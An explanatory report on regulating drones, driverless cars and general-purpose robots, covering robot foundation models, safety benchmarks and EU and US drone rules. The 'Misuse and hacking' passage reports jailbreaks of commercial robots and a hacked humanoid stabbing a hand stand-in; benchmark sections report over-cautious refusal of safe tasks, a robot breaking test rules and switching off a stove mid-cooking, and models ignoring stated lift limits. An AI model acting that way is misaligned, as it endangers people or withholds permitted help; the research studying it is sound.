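# How drones, autonomous vehicles and general-purpose robots are regulated in the EU, US, China and UK, and where the rules leave gaps

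## What is a general-purpose robot, and how are machines normally regulated?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors. The European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom regulate robots under several bodies of law rather than as a single class. Drones come under aviation law and driverless cars under road-vehicle law, while a welding arm or a robot vacuum cleaner comes under the law on machinery, workplaces or consumer products. These bodies of law developed around machines with a known job, but a general-purpose robot is meant to do many tasks in many places, often tasks that its maker did not list in advance.

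NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is an example. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes it as soft-bodied, slow-moving and 5 feet 6 inches tall. It folds laundry, unloads the dishwasher and waters plants, and runs for four hours on a charge, but it still needs help.

Researchers and lawyers often call such machines "embodied AI". Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define the term as AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They place it at the overlap between classical robotics, whose machines have bodies but little capacity to reason, and AI agents such as chatbots, which can reason but have no bodies. They also acknowledge that the term is partly a marketing device. The law firm CMS, in *Physical AI*, applies it broadly, to autonomous cars, drones, warehouse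 vehicles, domestic robots, medical robots and humanoids.

Most robots at work today are of the older, conventional kind. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, reports 177 such industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024, and 295,045 new installations in China that year. Robots that run on general AI models remain largely in research, pilots or early commercial use, and Liu found little direct data on how many there are.

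### From a programmed arm to a learned policy

A conventional industrial arm repeats a movement that an engineer programmed, inside a shielded cell. CMS gives the example of a welding robot that returns to the same point every time and stops if the workpiece is out of position. An inspector can learn nearly everything about such an arm before it starts, including its path, reach and top speed, and where the fence has to stand.

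A general-purpose robot runs on a robot policy, a program that turns what the robot senses and what people tell it into movements. Developers train the policy on examples instead of writing out each motion. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that serves as the policy, or as the basis for one, for many tasks and often many robot bodies. The leading type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs motor actions.

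Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, is a current example. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. A person asks the robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". Apollo walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

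Many humanoids use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). An "embodied reasoning" model drafts a high-level plan, and the VLA turns it into low-level commands. In DeepMind's system, the planning model also tracks progress and corrects course when a step fails, during tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

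The VLA then needs information about the robot and its surroundings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the technical summary of a smaller VLA in the same family, lists the model's inputs as text, images and proprioception, meaning the robot's readings of its own body, such as the angle of each joint. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to relate pictures to language. That training lets a robot connect the words "green bin" with part of the camera image even if nobody trained it on that particular bin.

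The VLA outputs numbers that describe movement, and developers have several ways to produce them. *MOTIF* (2026), a paper on transferring skills between robots, contrasts two well-known designs. Google's RT-2 divides the range of each motion into small steps, gives each step a token (the unit in which language models read and write), and predicts the next action token much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. The steps limit precision. If a hand can move ten centimetres and the model has 256 tokens for that range, the positions it can choose are about 0.4 millimetres apart, and the resulting errors can add up over a long movement. The model π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, avoids the steps by using a technique called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a smooth, continuous trajectory. A third method, FAST, keeps the tokens but compresses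 whole sequences of actions into fewer of them, according to *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026).

All of these outputs reach the motors through a low-level controller, which is usually conventional software. The controller compares the target position from the VLA with the joint's actual position, and adjusts the motor many times a second to close the gap. Meanwhile, the VLA uses new camera images to produce the next stretch of movement. Google DeepMind recommends leaving balance, force control and collision avoidance to such controllers, and adding hardware-specific safety mechanisms. Engineers can therefore test a force limit in a general-purpose robot's controller much as they would test one in a factory arm, but they cannot list the VLA's movements in advance, because these depend on the camera images and the user's instructions.

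### One model, several bodies

Sharing a control policy between robots is hard because robots differ in how many numbers they need in each command, what each number means and how often they need a new command (*CIALLO*, 2026). A policy that sends seven joint angles to an arm can't usefully control a hand with 22 moving joints. Some developers address this by padding every robot's commands to the same length. Others build a shared core and attach a separate module for each robot body.

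These methods now work well enough for companies to sell the result as a feature. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a single checkpoint of the VLA (one saved version of the model) ran the Apollo 2 humanoid with two different makes of hand and a pair of Franka arms with a simple gripper. Parada reports that the on-device version can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. On one unfamiliar robot, the Dexmate, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the hours spent on each task increased, which is still some way short of mastery.

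Skills can also transfer from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data. DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises that the model can control any type of robot and do tasks outside its training. However, the technical summary of the on-device model gives its intended use as "a core component in robotics systems" and notes that it generalises poorly to tasks far from its training data. The summary excludes the risks of mobile robots from its scope because the developers tested the model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place.

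The policy can also change after the robot is sold. In January 2026, 1X announced an AI update for NEO that the company says lets the robot attempt new tasks on request, with objects and in places it has never encountered (1X, 2026). Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models through an online service, in which customers' robots take commands from a model running in the cloud. Whoever hosts the model can replace it overnight, changing how the robots behave without anyone touching them. Liu sees this as separating the place where a company controls a robot's abilities from the place where people live with the effects.

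### The regulator's tools

Governments have a fairly small set of tools for keeping machines safe, and most regimes combine several.

Type approval is the most demanding check before sale, because a public authority must approve a product's design before anyone may sell it. In Europe, for instance, a carmaker submits documents and sample vehicles for testing, and the authority issues a certificate for that type of car. The maker can then build any number of copies, as long as each matches the certificate.

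Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and puts it on the market. The regulator checks only afterwards, by buying samples and investigating complaints, and can order a recall. The United States regulates the safety of new cars this way.

The EU has its own procedure, conformity assessment, for most manufactured goods. The legislation sets broad requirements, such as that moving parts must not crush people. The manufacturer studies the product's hazards, designs against them, assembles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For many products, the manufacturer does all of this alone. For some riskier ones, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, must also examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system. The procedure starts again after a substantial modification, meaning a change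 after sale large enough for the law to treat the product as new. Such a change can also shift legal duties to a different firm. CMS notes that an integrator, the firm that fits a robot into a customer's operation, may legally become the robot's manufacturer by modifying it.

Technical standards give designers the specifics that broad legal requirements leave out, such as how quickly an emergency stop must work. Committees of engineers, companies and other interested parties write them. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it is often the cheapest way to show compliance. In the EU, if the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Publication by the standards body alone does not create this "presumption of conformity". At the end of June 2026,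 CMS noted, the 2025 edition of the main standard for industrial robots was still not listed in the Official Journal.

Operator licences apply to the user of a machine. Airlines, pilots and taxi firms need permission to work, while someone running a dishwasher does not. The authority that grants permission looks at training, maintenance and procedures as well as equipment. It may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can restrict the permission to certain places or hours, or withdraw it.

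Liability applies after someone has been harmed. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must prove that somebody was careless. Many countries hold makers of defective products to strict liability, under which the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The prospect of paying compensation gives makers and their insurers a reason to prevent further injuries.

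### Levels of driving and kinds of drone flight

For cars, regulators also need to know whether a person or the system is driving. Most of them use a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. The scale relies on two terms, automated driving system (ADS) and operational design domain (ODD). An ADS is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within its ODD, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that the developer designed the system for.

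| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives within its ODD | May stop watching, but must take over when the system requests it |
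| 4 | Drives within its ODD and reaches a safe state unaided if something fails | Nothing, while the car stays within the ODD |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver reasonably could | Nothing |

The important line is between levels 2 and 3, because only cars at level 3 and above have an ADS. The human is still the driver of a level 2 car, even if it steers itself along a motorway for an hour without a mistake. The levels measure how much a car relies on a human, not how well it drives. A level 4 taxi confined to a few well-mapped districts ranks above a level 2 car that can drive on most of a continent's roads, because the taxi does not need a human to take over.

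Aviation regulators draw a simpler distinction, between automatic and autonomous drones. An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set before take-off, and a remote pilot has to step in if something unexpected happens. An autonomous drone completes the flight safely without a pilot's intervention, even then. If a crane swings across the drone's path while it is surveying a field, the pilot of an automatic drone has to avoid the crane, whereas an autonomous drone has to find another way or land by itself. A drone flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) is not necessarily autonomous, because the person responsible for it may still be steering it by video.

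### Four shared assumptions

The tools differ in who checks the machine and when, but they rest on the same four assumptions.

The first is a declared purpose. Under most safety law, the manufacturer and the authorities assess a product against its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares, and against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The purpose determines which hazards the manufacturer studies, which standards apply and which tests make sense. A court deciding whether a product was defective will also ask what it was for.

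Regulators also expect a machine to be used within defined limits. A factory robot works in its cell, an automated driving system (ADS) is designed for a specified set of conditions called its operational design domain (ODD), and a drone operator has permission for certain kinds of flight over certain kinds of ground. Test results hold for conditions similar to those tested, so someone has to be able to describe the conditions of use.

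A certificate or declaration also describes a product at one moment, which works only if the design stays the same. The law treats change as a discrete event. When the maker alters the product, someone judges whether the alteration is large enough to matter, and if it is, the assessment starts again. CMS lists predictability and a fixed function among the assumptions behind current law.

Finally, every one of these tools needs one identifiable person or company in charge. Type approval has an applicant, a CE declaration has a signatory and a licence has a holder. The driver has traditionally been in charge on the road, the pilot in the air and the employer in the factory. Inspectors need to know whom to order to stop a machine, and injured people need to know whom to sue.

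## What harm can a robot run by a foundation model do?

A robot run by a foundation model can crush a hand or fall on a toddler, as any heavy powered machine can. It can also do harm when every motor and sensor works properly, if the model misreads the scene or the request. Regulators have long experience with crushing and falling hazards but very little with harm caused by this kind of error.

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups. Physical risks include accidents and deliberate harm by people who misuse robots. Informational risks arise because a robot carries cameras and microphones into private places, and because it can repeat a chatbot's mistakes to people who trust it. Economic risks include the loss of manual jobs and the concentration of wealth and power among robot owners. Social risks include discrimination, unhealthy attachment to machines and confusion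 over who is responsible for an injury.

Safety law exists mainly to control physical harm. Cybersecurity risks belong in this category because an intruder who takes over a robot can make it move. Data-protection, employment and equality law cover some of the other harms.

### The injuries on record

Many of the hazards of a humanoid robot are common to factory machines. The robot is heavy, its joints can trap fingers and its battery can catch fire. It also stays upright only while its motors run, so cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can make it fall on somebody. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks.

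Several reported injuries involving humanoids happened at public shows. Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (The Asia Business Daily) that a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree kicked a kindergarten boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang. The boy had leaned in close as the robot made a spinning kick during a martial-arts routine. He reportedly escaped serious injury. In March, a G1 had hurt a child at a festival in Shanxi by swinging its arm during a dance.

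*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot, in Xinjiang, had worked "as intended". They may well be right, because robots that give this sort of performance play back programmed moves. The case is therefore poor evidence about foundation models. A barrier between the robot and the crowd would have prevented the injury.

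Conventional robots have caused worse harm. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a 2019 case from the files of the US workplace-safety regulator. An employee troubleshooting a laser went inside the machine and closed its interlocked door. An interlock normally keeps a machine from running while its door is open. The robot arm then struck the employee, who needed hospital treatment.

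Sceptics conclude that ordinary machinery is still the main danger, because too few robots run on foundation models to hurt many people. Deployment figures largely support them, although estimates vary. More than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026), and the American companies Figure AI and Tesla each accounted for a few hundred at most. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares that with another global count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a still higher Chinese count. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives the newest figure,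 Counterpoint's total of more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026. Even the largest of these numbers is a small fraction of the industrial robots that China installed in 2024.

Few of the humanoids do chores, either. Counterpoint Research estimated that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. IDC (2026) estimated that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Humanoid shipments are also a rough proxy for the number of robots run by foundation models, because some humanoids only replay set routines and some of the robots that run on foundation models are tabletop arms.

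The sceptics are right about the record to date, but it is weak evidence about the risk per robot. A few injuries among a few machines could mean a low injury rate or a high one, and these shipment counts do not include hours of use. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots arrived, but this does not establish that the AI caused the rise. Most current knowledge about the new hazards comes from experiments.

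### How often the robots fail

In April 2025, *π0.5* (2025) presented the first robot system with end-to-end learning that could clean a kitchen or bedroom in a home it had never encountered. A demonstration like that shows that a robot can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. When other researchers later tested versions of the same model on unfamiliar tabletop tasks, the success rates were low. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that the model completed 27% of 30 trials with a real arm in a workroom, compared with 90% for the paper's own best model.

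*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison by Apple researchers, tested AI models on real robot arms. Each model had nine attempts at each of twelve tasks, such as nesting cups or putting every tool except the hammer in a bin. π0.5 succeeded in 30 of its 108 trials and FLUX 3 Action, another model trained for robots, in 49. Both sometimes picked up the hammer. Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model with no training on these tasks, succeeded in 104 when connected to the arm.

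The comparison somewhat favours the general model because it could restart the arm after a controller error, whereas such an error ended the other models' trials. The general model was also slow, taking an average of 280 seconds per successful trial, of which the arm spent 211 waiting for the model to reason. Most of the model's difficulties came from collisions with the table, the walls of the bin or the arm itself. Some triggered a reflex in the arm's conventional controller, which stops the arm when the force exceeds a set limit.

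Results this good do not carry over to harder tasks. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, another general model, succeeded in 49 of 50 simulated trials on tasks like stacking blocks and turning a mug upright. On RoboDojo, a more demanding benchmark, it averaged 22.48%, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). That was better than the best public robot policy, but Astra failed every attempt at one task that a specialised model completed 90% of the time. *RobotWorld* (2026) tested five general models on 84 tasks with many types of robot, and the best model completed 16. In *Look Before You Move* (2026), a mobile robot that had to find and carry objects around a real office succeeded 38% of the time.

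The highest figure for work in homes comes from Sunday, a company that reports a 99.1% success rate at folding laundry for its household robot, Memo. The test covered nine types of garment in homes new to the robot, with no extra training, according to humanoid.guide. If the figure holds up outside the company's own test, a robot that folds 30 garments a week would fail about once a month. A badly folded shirt is harmless, but the same failure rate would be alarming in a robot that carries pans of boiling water, and a general-purpose robot may do both jobs.

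### A wrong reading of the scene

Some failures are only a nuisance, such as a gripper closing on air. It is more dangerous when a robot misjudges what is in front of it, because it may then successfully carry out the wrong action. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies for this sort of common sense in 7,000 simulated set-ups across 1,009 indoor scenes. It included only set-ups that a conventional planner with full information about the scene had already solved. No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of the eight tasks. In clutter, the policies went for the wrong object about 30% of the time. When the task was to lift an object by the appropriate part, such as the handle of a hot pan, they chose the correct part only about half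 the time. More detailed instructions hardly helped.

New surroundings can expose errors that earlier tests missed. All four policies in *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, did worse under conditions that differed from their training, and one policy's score fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. *HomeLoop* (2026) moved a simulated household robot, run by Google's Gemma model, from one house to ten others. The robot had passed eleven tasks in the original house, but it failed nine of them in at least one of the new houses. In 15 runs it also broke the test's rules, which it had never done in the first house. One task was tried in eight homes, and in seven of them the robot switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. It was dexterous enough for the job but misjudged the situation, and a certificate based on tests in the first house would have missed the problem.

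### Whether the model recognises danger

A harmless request can become dangerous because of something in the room. Bringing someone a glass of water is usually safe, but less so if they are repairing an electrical socket. *GuardianBench* (2026) treats whether a request is safe in its surroundings as something a robot has to judge before it moves, and neither a chatbot's training against harmful text nor a low-level limit on force as designed for that judgement.

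In September 2025, Google DeepMind's robotics team tested how well foundation models understand physical danger (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). The team wrote 319 scenarios from real hospital reports, including one in which a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The leading models of the time named the likely type of injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They did worse at judging whether a proposed action would help, with a top score of 74%. On video, the accuracy of two of the three models dropped by 27% and 40%. The researchers also told models about a robot's physical limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the stated limit between 38.6% and 75% of the time.

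Those models are now more than a year old. In November 2026, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,632 decisions, using images from AI-generated video. For each decision, the model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. When the images showed a task already under way, it could also choose to recover from a failure or call a human. It then had to name the hazard and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right in 56.1% of the decisions from a single image and 61.5% of those from a sequence.

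Many of the remaining errors were excess caution, so they should not all be read as accidents. Opus 5.5 held back in 49.2% of the single-image cases in which it could safely have proceeded. It never agreed to a harmful request, and it went straight ahead in fewer than 5% of the cases that called for refusal, a question, precautions or human help. A household would find such a robot irritating more often than dangerous. GPT-6 Astra had a more worrying weakness. Even in sequences where it correctly chose to take precautions and correctly identified the hazard, its plan for handling the hazard was inadequate 27.1% of the time.

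Small models built for robots did much worse. One of them, RoboBrain2.0-7B, accepted 24.8% of the harmful requests that came with a single image and 83.5% of those that came with a sequence. Developers have reasons to put small models on robots, because they are fast and can run without a connection to a data centre. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, and the models then accepted almost no harmful requests. On single images, the larger of the two held back in only 17.4% of the cases where going ahead was safe, less often than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and got 52.2% of all decisions fully right. On sequences, both models held back in 71.9% of the cases where going ahead was safe. A small model can be both cautious and useful when it judges a single image, but in this experiment caution made the models less useful once a task was under way.

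### Requests nobody tested

The maker of a washing machine with a dozen programmes can test them all, but a general-purpose robot accepts any instruction, so its maker cannot test every task. Physical Intelligence asked its π0.7 model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of that task with the appliance. The robot made several false starts and completed part of the job, then did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The product is meant to attempt unfamiliar tasks, so a customer may be the first person to try a given combination of task, appliance and kitchen.

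Vague instructions can also make robots fail more often. Bagherieh and colleagues compared ordinary instructions with vague ones on a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. With vague instructions, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.2% for π0.5 and from 42.9% to 28.4% for FLUX 3 Action. A general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, lost less than two percentage points. The weakness may therefore be temporary, at least for robots whose owners can wait while a large model reasons.

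### Misuse and hacking

Some prompts can get around the safeguards of language models. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have shown commercially available robots inherit this weakness, which can lead to physical harm. It has also led commercial robots to disclose proprietary information.

An attacker may also take control of a robot through its software. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports research from the IROS 2026 robotics conference in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. The test shows that such an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out on a person. Industrial machines have security flaws too, but a fence limits what an intruder can reach with a welding arm, while a humanoid in a kitchen can walk around and pick up a knife.

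There is little research on the problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as collisions and falls, and fewer addressed cybersecurity.

### The same fault in many robots

Carmakers have recalled whole lines of cars over a single bad part, and robots that run the same foundation model can likewise share a flaw in judgement. If one version of a model mistakes a sleeping cat for a cushion, every robot running that version is liable to make the same mistake, in thousands of homes on the same day. The humanoid market is already concentrated, with Agibot holding over 43% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and Unitree 31%, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. However, these shares don't show how many of the robots run the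 same software.

Buying robots from different makers may not help much. Guru and colleagues found that five policies with quite different designs failed in highly correlated ways. They suspect the cause is DROID, a public dataset on which all five had been fine-tuned. If they are right, two competing companies could sell robots with the same weakness without sharing any code.

A replacement model can also be far better or worse than the last one. In Apple's simulated tests, the success rate was 82.8% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5, in otherwise identical software. An update could therefore improve or degrade a whole fleet at once. Robots that learn on the job can change even without a new model. When the Apple team let the system keep notes on its own practice attempts, its success rate on a set of two-armed tasks rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. Two robots that were identical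 when they left the factory could behave quite differently a month later, so testing one would no longer show how the other behaves.

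## How do aviation rules govern a drone that flies itself?

Aviation authorities regulate flights as well as aircraft. A drone may need no permission to film a field while its pilot watches it, but need government authorisation to fly over the next town out of the pilot's sight. For machines with many uses, this has an advantage over a single check before sale, because a new use can trigger a new assessment. But most of the rules assume that a human pilot directs the flight, and the four jurisdictions differ in what they require when a learned model directs it instead.

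### Three categories of flight in the EU

The EU regulates drones mainly through two regulations from 2019. Regulation 2019/945 covers the drone as a product, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) covers its use. The latter regulation sorts flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories.

Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg at take-off, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with a few exceptions, remain in the pilot's sight. It may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. New drones sold for this category normally carry a class label, which the manufacturer obtains through conformity assessment, much as with other CE-marked products.

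A flight that breaks any of these conditions moves to the specific category. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives the example of a 10 kg drone flying close to people, where the limit is 4 kg. The operator must then assess the risks and apply to the national aviation authority for an operational authorisation. But for a "standard scenario", a type of flight for which the regulation already lists the precautions, the operator only submits a declaration. An organisation that holds a light unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator certificate can also receive the power to authorise its own flights.

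The rules for the certified category resemble those for ordinary aviation. The category covers drones that carry people, drones carrying dangerous goods that could seriously endanger others in a crash, and large drones flown over crowds. An authority can also put a flight in this category if it concludes that lesser measures would not control the risk. The aircraft and the operator both need certificates, and the pilot normally needs a licence.

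### A worked risk assessment

The usual way to assess a flight in the specific category is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which a group of national aviation authorities developed. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted version 2.5 and left version 2.0 in force.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the new version in ten steps. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The target for collisions with crewed aircraft is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in most uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

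Expected deaths on the ground per flight hour equal the rate at which the operator loses control of the drone, multiplied by the average number of deaths per loss of control. If one loss of control in 100 kills someone, the operator must lose control less than once in 10,000 hours to meet the target of less than one death per million hours. SORA replaces most of this arithmetic with risk classes, in which each step represents roughly a factor of ten.

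Suppose a company wants to fly medical supplies that are not dangerous goods between two clinics. Its drone is 2 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The route crosses a suburb, and the drone would fly below 120 metres and out of the pilot's sight.

The company first describes the operation (step 1), including the volume of air the drone will use and a buffer on the ground around it. It then finds the highest population density in that area. For a drone of this size and speed, a density below 5,000 people per square kilometre gives a ground risk class of 6 (step 2). The company can subtract one point if most of the people below are indoors and the drone is not expected to break through a roof. It can subtract another for a parachute supported by adequate evidence, which leaves a final class of 4 (step 3).

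Air risk runs from class a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to class d, where they are common. Low-level uncontrolled airspace over a town normally falls in class c (step 4). The company may use local evidence to argue for a lower class (step 5), and must have a way to detect and avoid any crewed aircraft the drone could still meet (step 6).

The ground and air classes together give the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI and determines how much evidence the company has to provide (step 7). For this flight it is IV. The company must also keep the drone from flying away into neighbouring areas (step 8). These extend as far as the drone could travel in three minutes at top speed, which here is 5.4 kilometres. Finally, the company addresses 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, training and design (step 9), and assembles the evidence into a portfolio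 that amounts to a safety case (step 10).

The result changes if the same drone crosses farmland instead, even if the company claims no credit for people being indoors:

| | Over the suburb | Over farmland |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 5,000 | Under 50 |
| Initial ground risk class | 6 | 4 |
| Credit for people indoors | −1 | None claimed |
| Credit for the parachute | −1 | −1 |
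| Final ground risk class | 4 | 3 |
| Air risk class | c | b |
| SAIL | IV | II |
| Evidence on the drone's design | Verification report from EASA | Designer's own statement, if the authority accepts it |

The last row matters most for a drone run by a learned model. At levels I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's statement that the design meets the requirements. At level IV, EASA checks the design itself, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, aviation's version of type approval. The suburban flight is at level IV, the lowest level at which EASA checks the design. If the company shows that few crewed aircraft use that airspace, the air class drops to b and the SAIL to III, and the designer's statement can replace EASA's check.

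SORA also covers only fatal injuries to people not involved in the flight, either on the ground or in other aircraft. It leaves out non-fatal injuries, privacy, security, damage to critical infrastructure and collisions between two drones, although authorities can consider other kinds of harm separately.

### A drone that chooses its own route

EU law counts a drone operation as autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene, which is a narrower test than whether the drone can finish its flight without help. If a learned model picks the route but a pilot can override it, the operation is not autonomous. It is also not automatic in EASA's sense, because nobody programmed the route in advance.

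EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) states that autonomous drones may not fly in the open category, because they need more technical verification than the category provides for. The regulation itself requires the pilot to be able to maintain control, except when the radio link fails, but it does not restrict what may steer the drone while the pilot watches. A small drone steered by a learned model therefore seems to be allowed in the open category if the pilot can override it, even if nobody outside the manufacturer has assessed how the model makes decisions. EASA's description of autonomy as the use of AI to handle unforeseen events could support a stricter reading, but it is guidance, not law.

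Autonomous flights are allowed in the specific category. The operator doesn't have to name a pilot for each flight, but must assign the pilot's duties, which include avoiding crewed aircraft and stopping a flight that becomes dangerous. The declaration shortcut is of little use for autonomous flights. For example, the standard scenario for flights within the pilot's sight over controlled ground requires a pilot who can maintain control and flies only one drone at a time. An operator of autonomous drones would ordinarily need a full authorisation or the certificate that lets it authorise its own flights.

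SORA deals with route choice mainly by setting boundaries. The operator can describe a corridor for each planned path or, as EASA allows, a larger volume in which paths vary between flights. The ground class depends on the most crowded part of the area, so the assessment covers even the worst route the model could choose inside it. This is a sensible way to handle software that nobody can fully predict, as long as the drone stays inside the boundary even when the model fails. If the model also has to detect other aircraft, the boundary does not help with that task, and somebody has to test the model's perception.

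A change of task is harder to fit into these rules. The operator has to describe the activity and the purpose of the flight, and must apply for an updated authorisation before making a significant change to the operation. A drone authorised to inspect roofs cannot lawfully switch by itself to delivering parcels without that update. The operator of a general-purpose drone would have to foresee all its tasks and get them authorised, which is difficult for any general-purpose robot. An operator with self-authorisation powers could approve a new task much faster, because it assesses the risk and accepts the result itself.

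Researchers worry about shared faults in ground robots, and SORA addresses them in drones to a limited extent. EASA recommends that operators of drones flying in formation, such as those in light shows, examine failures that could affect many drones at once. A fleet of delivery drones running the same model could also fail together, even if the drones don't fly in formation.

### EASA's work on machine learning

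None of this covers how to check a learned model. Aviation engineers normally verify software by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a neural network has no specific line of code that makes a drone avoid a crane. EASA has been developing an alternative, partly through projects with the company Daedalean on neural networks that use camera images to guide a landing.

The alternative is called learning assurance. The developer first defines the model's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it must work, such as types of runway, light and weather. The developer must then show that the training and test data cover that domain, measure the model's performance on new data, and confirm that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one in the laboratory. In flight, a monitor should detect when conditions leave the domain. EASA's guidance is written for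 models that do not change after approval, so it does not suit a robot that keeps learning while in use.

EASA sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person as a team, and level 3 acts with little or no human oversight. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications also respond to the EU's AI Act, which leaves most aircraft safety to aviation legislation. The proposal covers only levels 1 and 2. A drone that no pilot can override would belong to level 3, so EASA's method is least developed for the most autonomous flights that EU law permits.

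Learning assurance also suits a narrow model better than a foundation model. An engineer can list the conditions in which a runway detector must work and photograph a good sample of them. It is much harder to list such conditions for a model that was trained on a large part of the internet and accepts any instruction in ordinary language.

### From pilot to operator in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drones under a rule called Part 107. The FAA finalised the rule in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and amended it in 2021 to permit some flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. A certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight, must normally keep the drone in sight and must be able to direct it. The drone needs no airworthiness certificate.

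Under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones, a learned model may steer the drone if the pilot can still take over, and the FAA does not test the model first. The EU's open category is similar. Companies need special permission from the FAA to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and the National Business Aviation Association's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) describes the result as a "web of waivers and exemptions".

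In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists package delivery, farming, surveying, infrastructure inspection and public safety among the intended uses. The drones would fly at low altitude and could not carry people.

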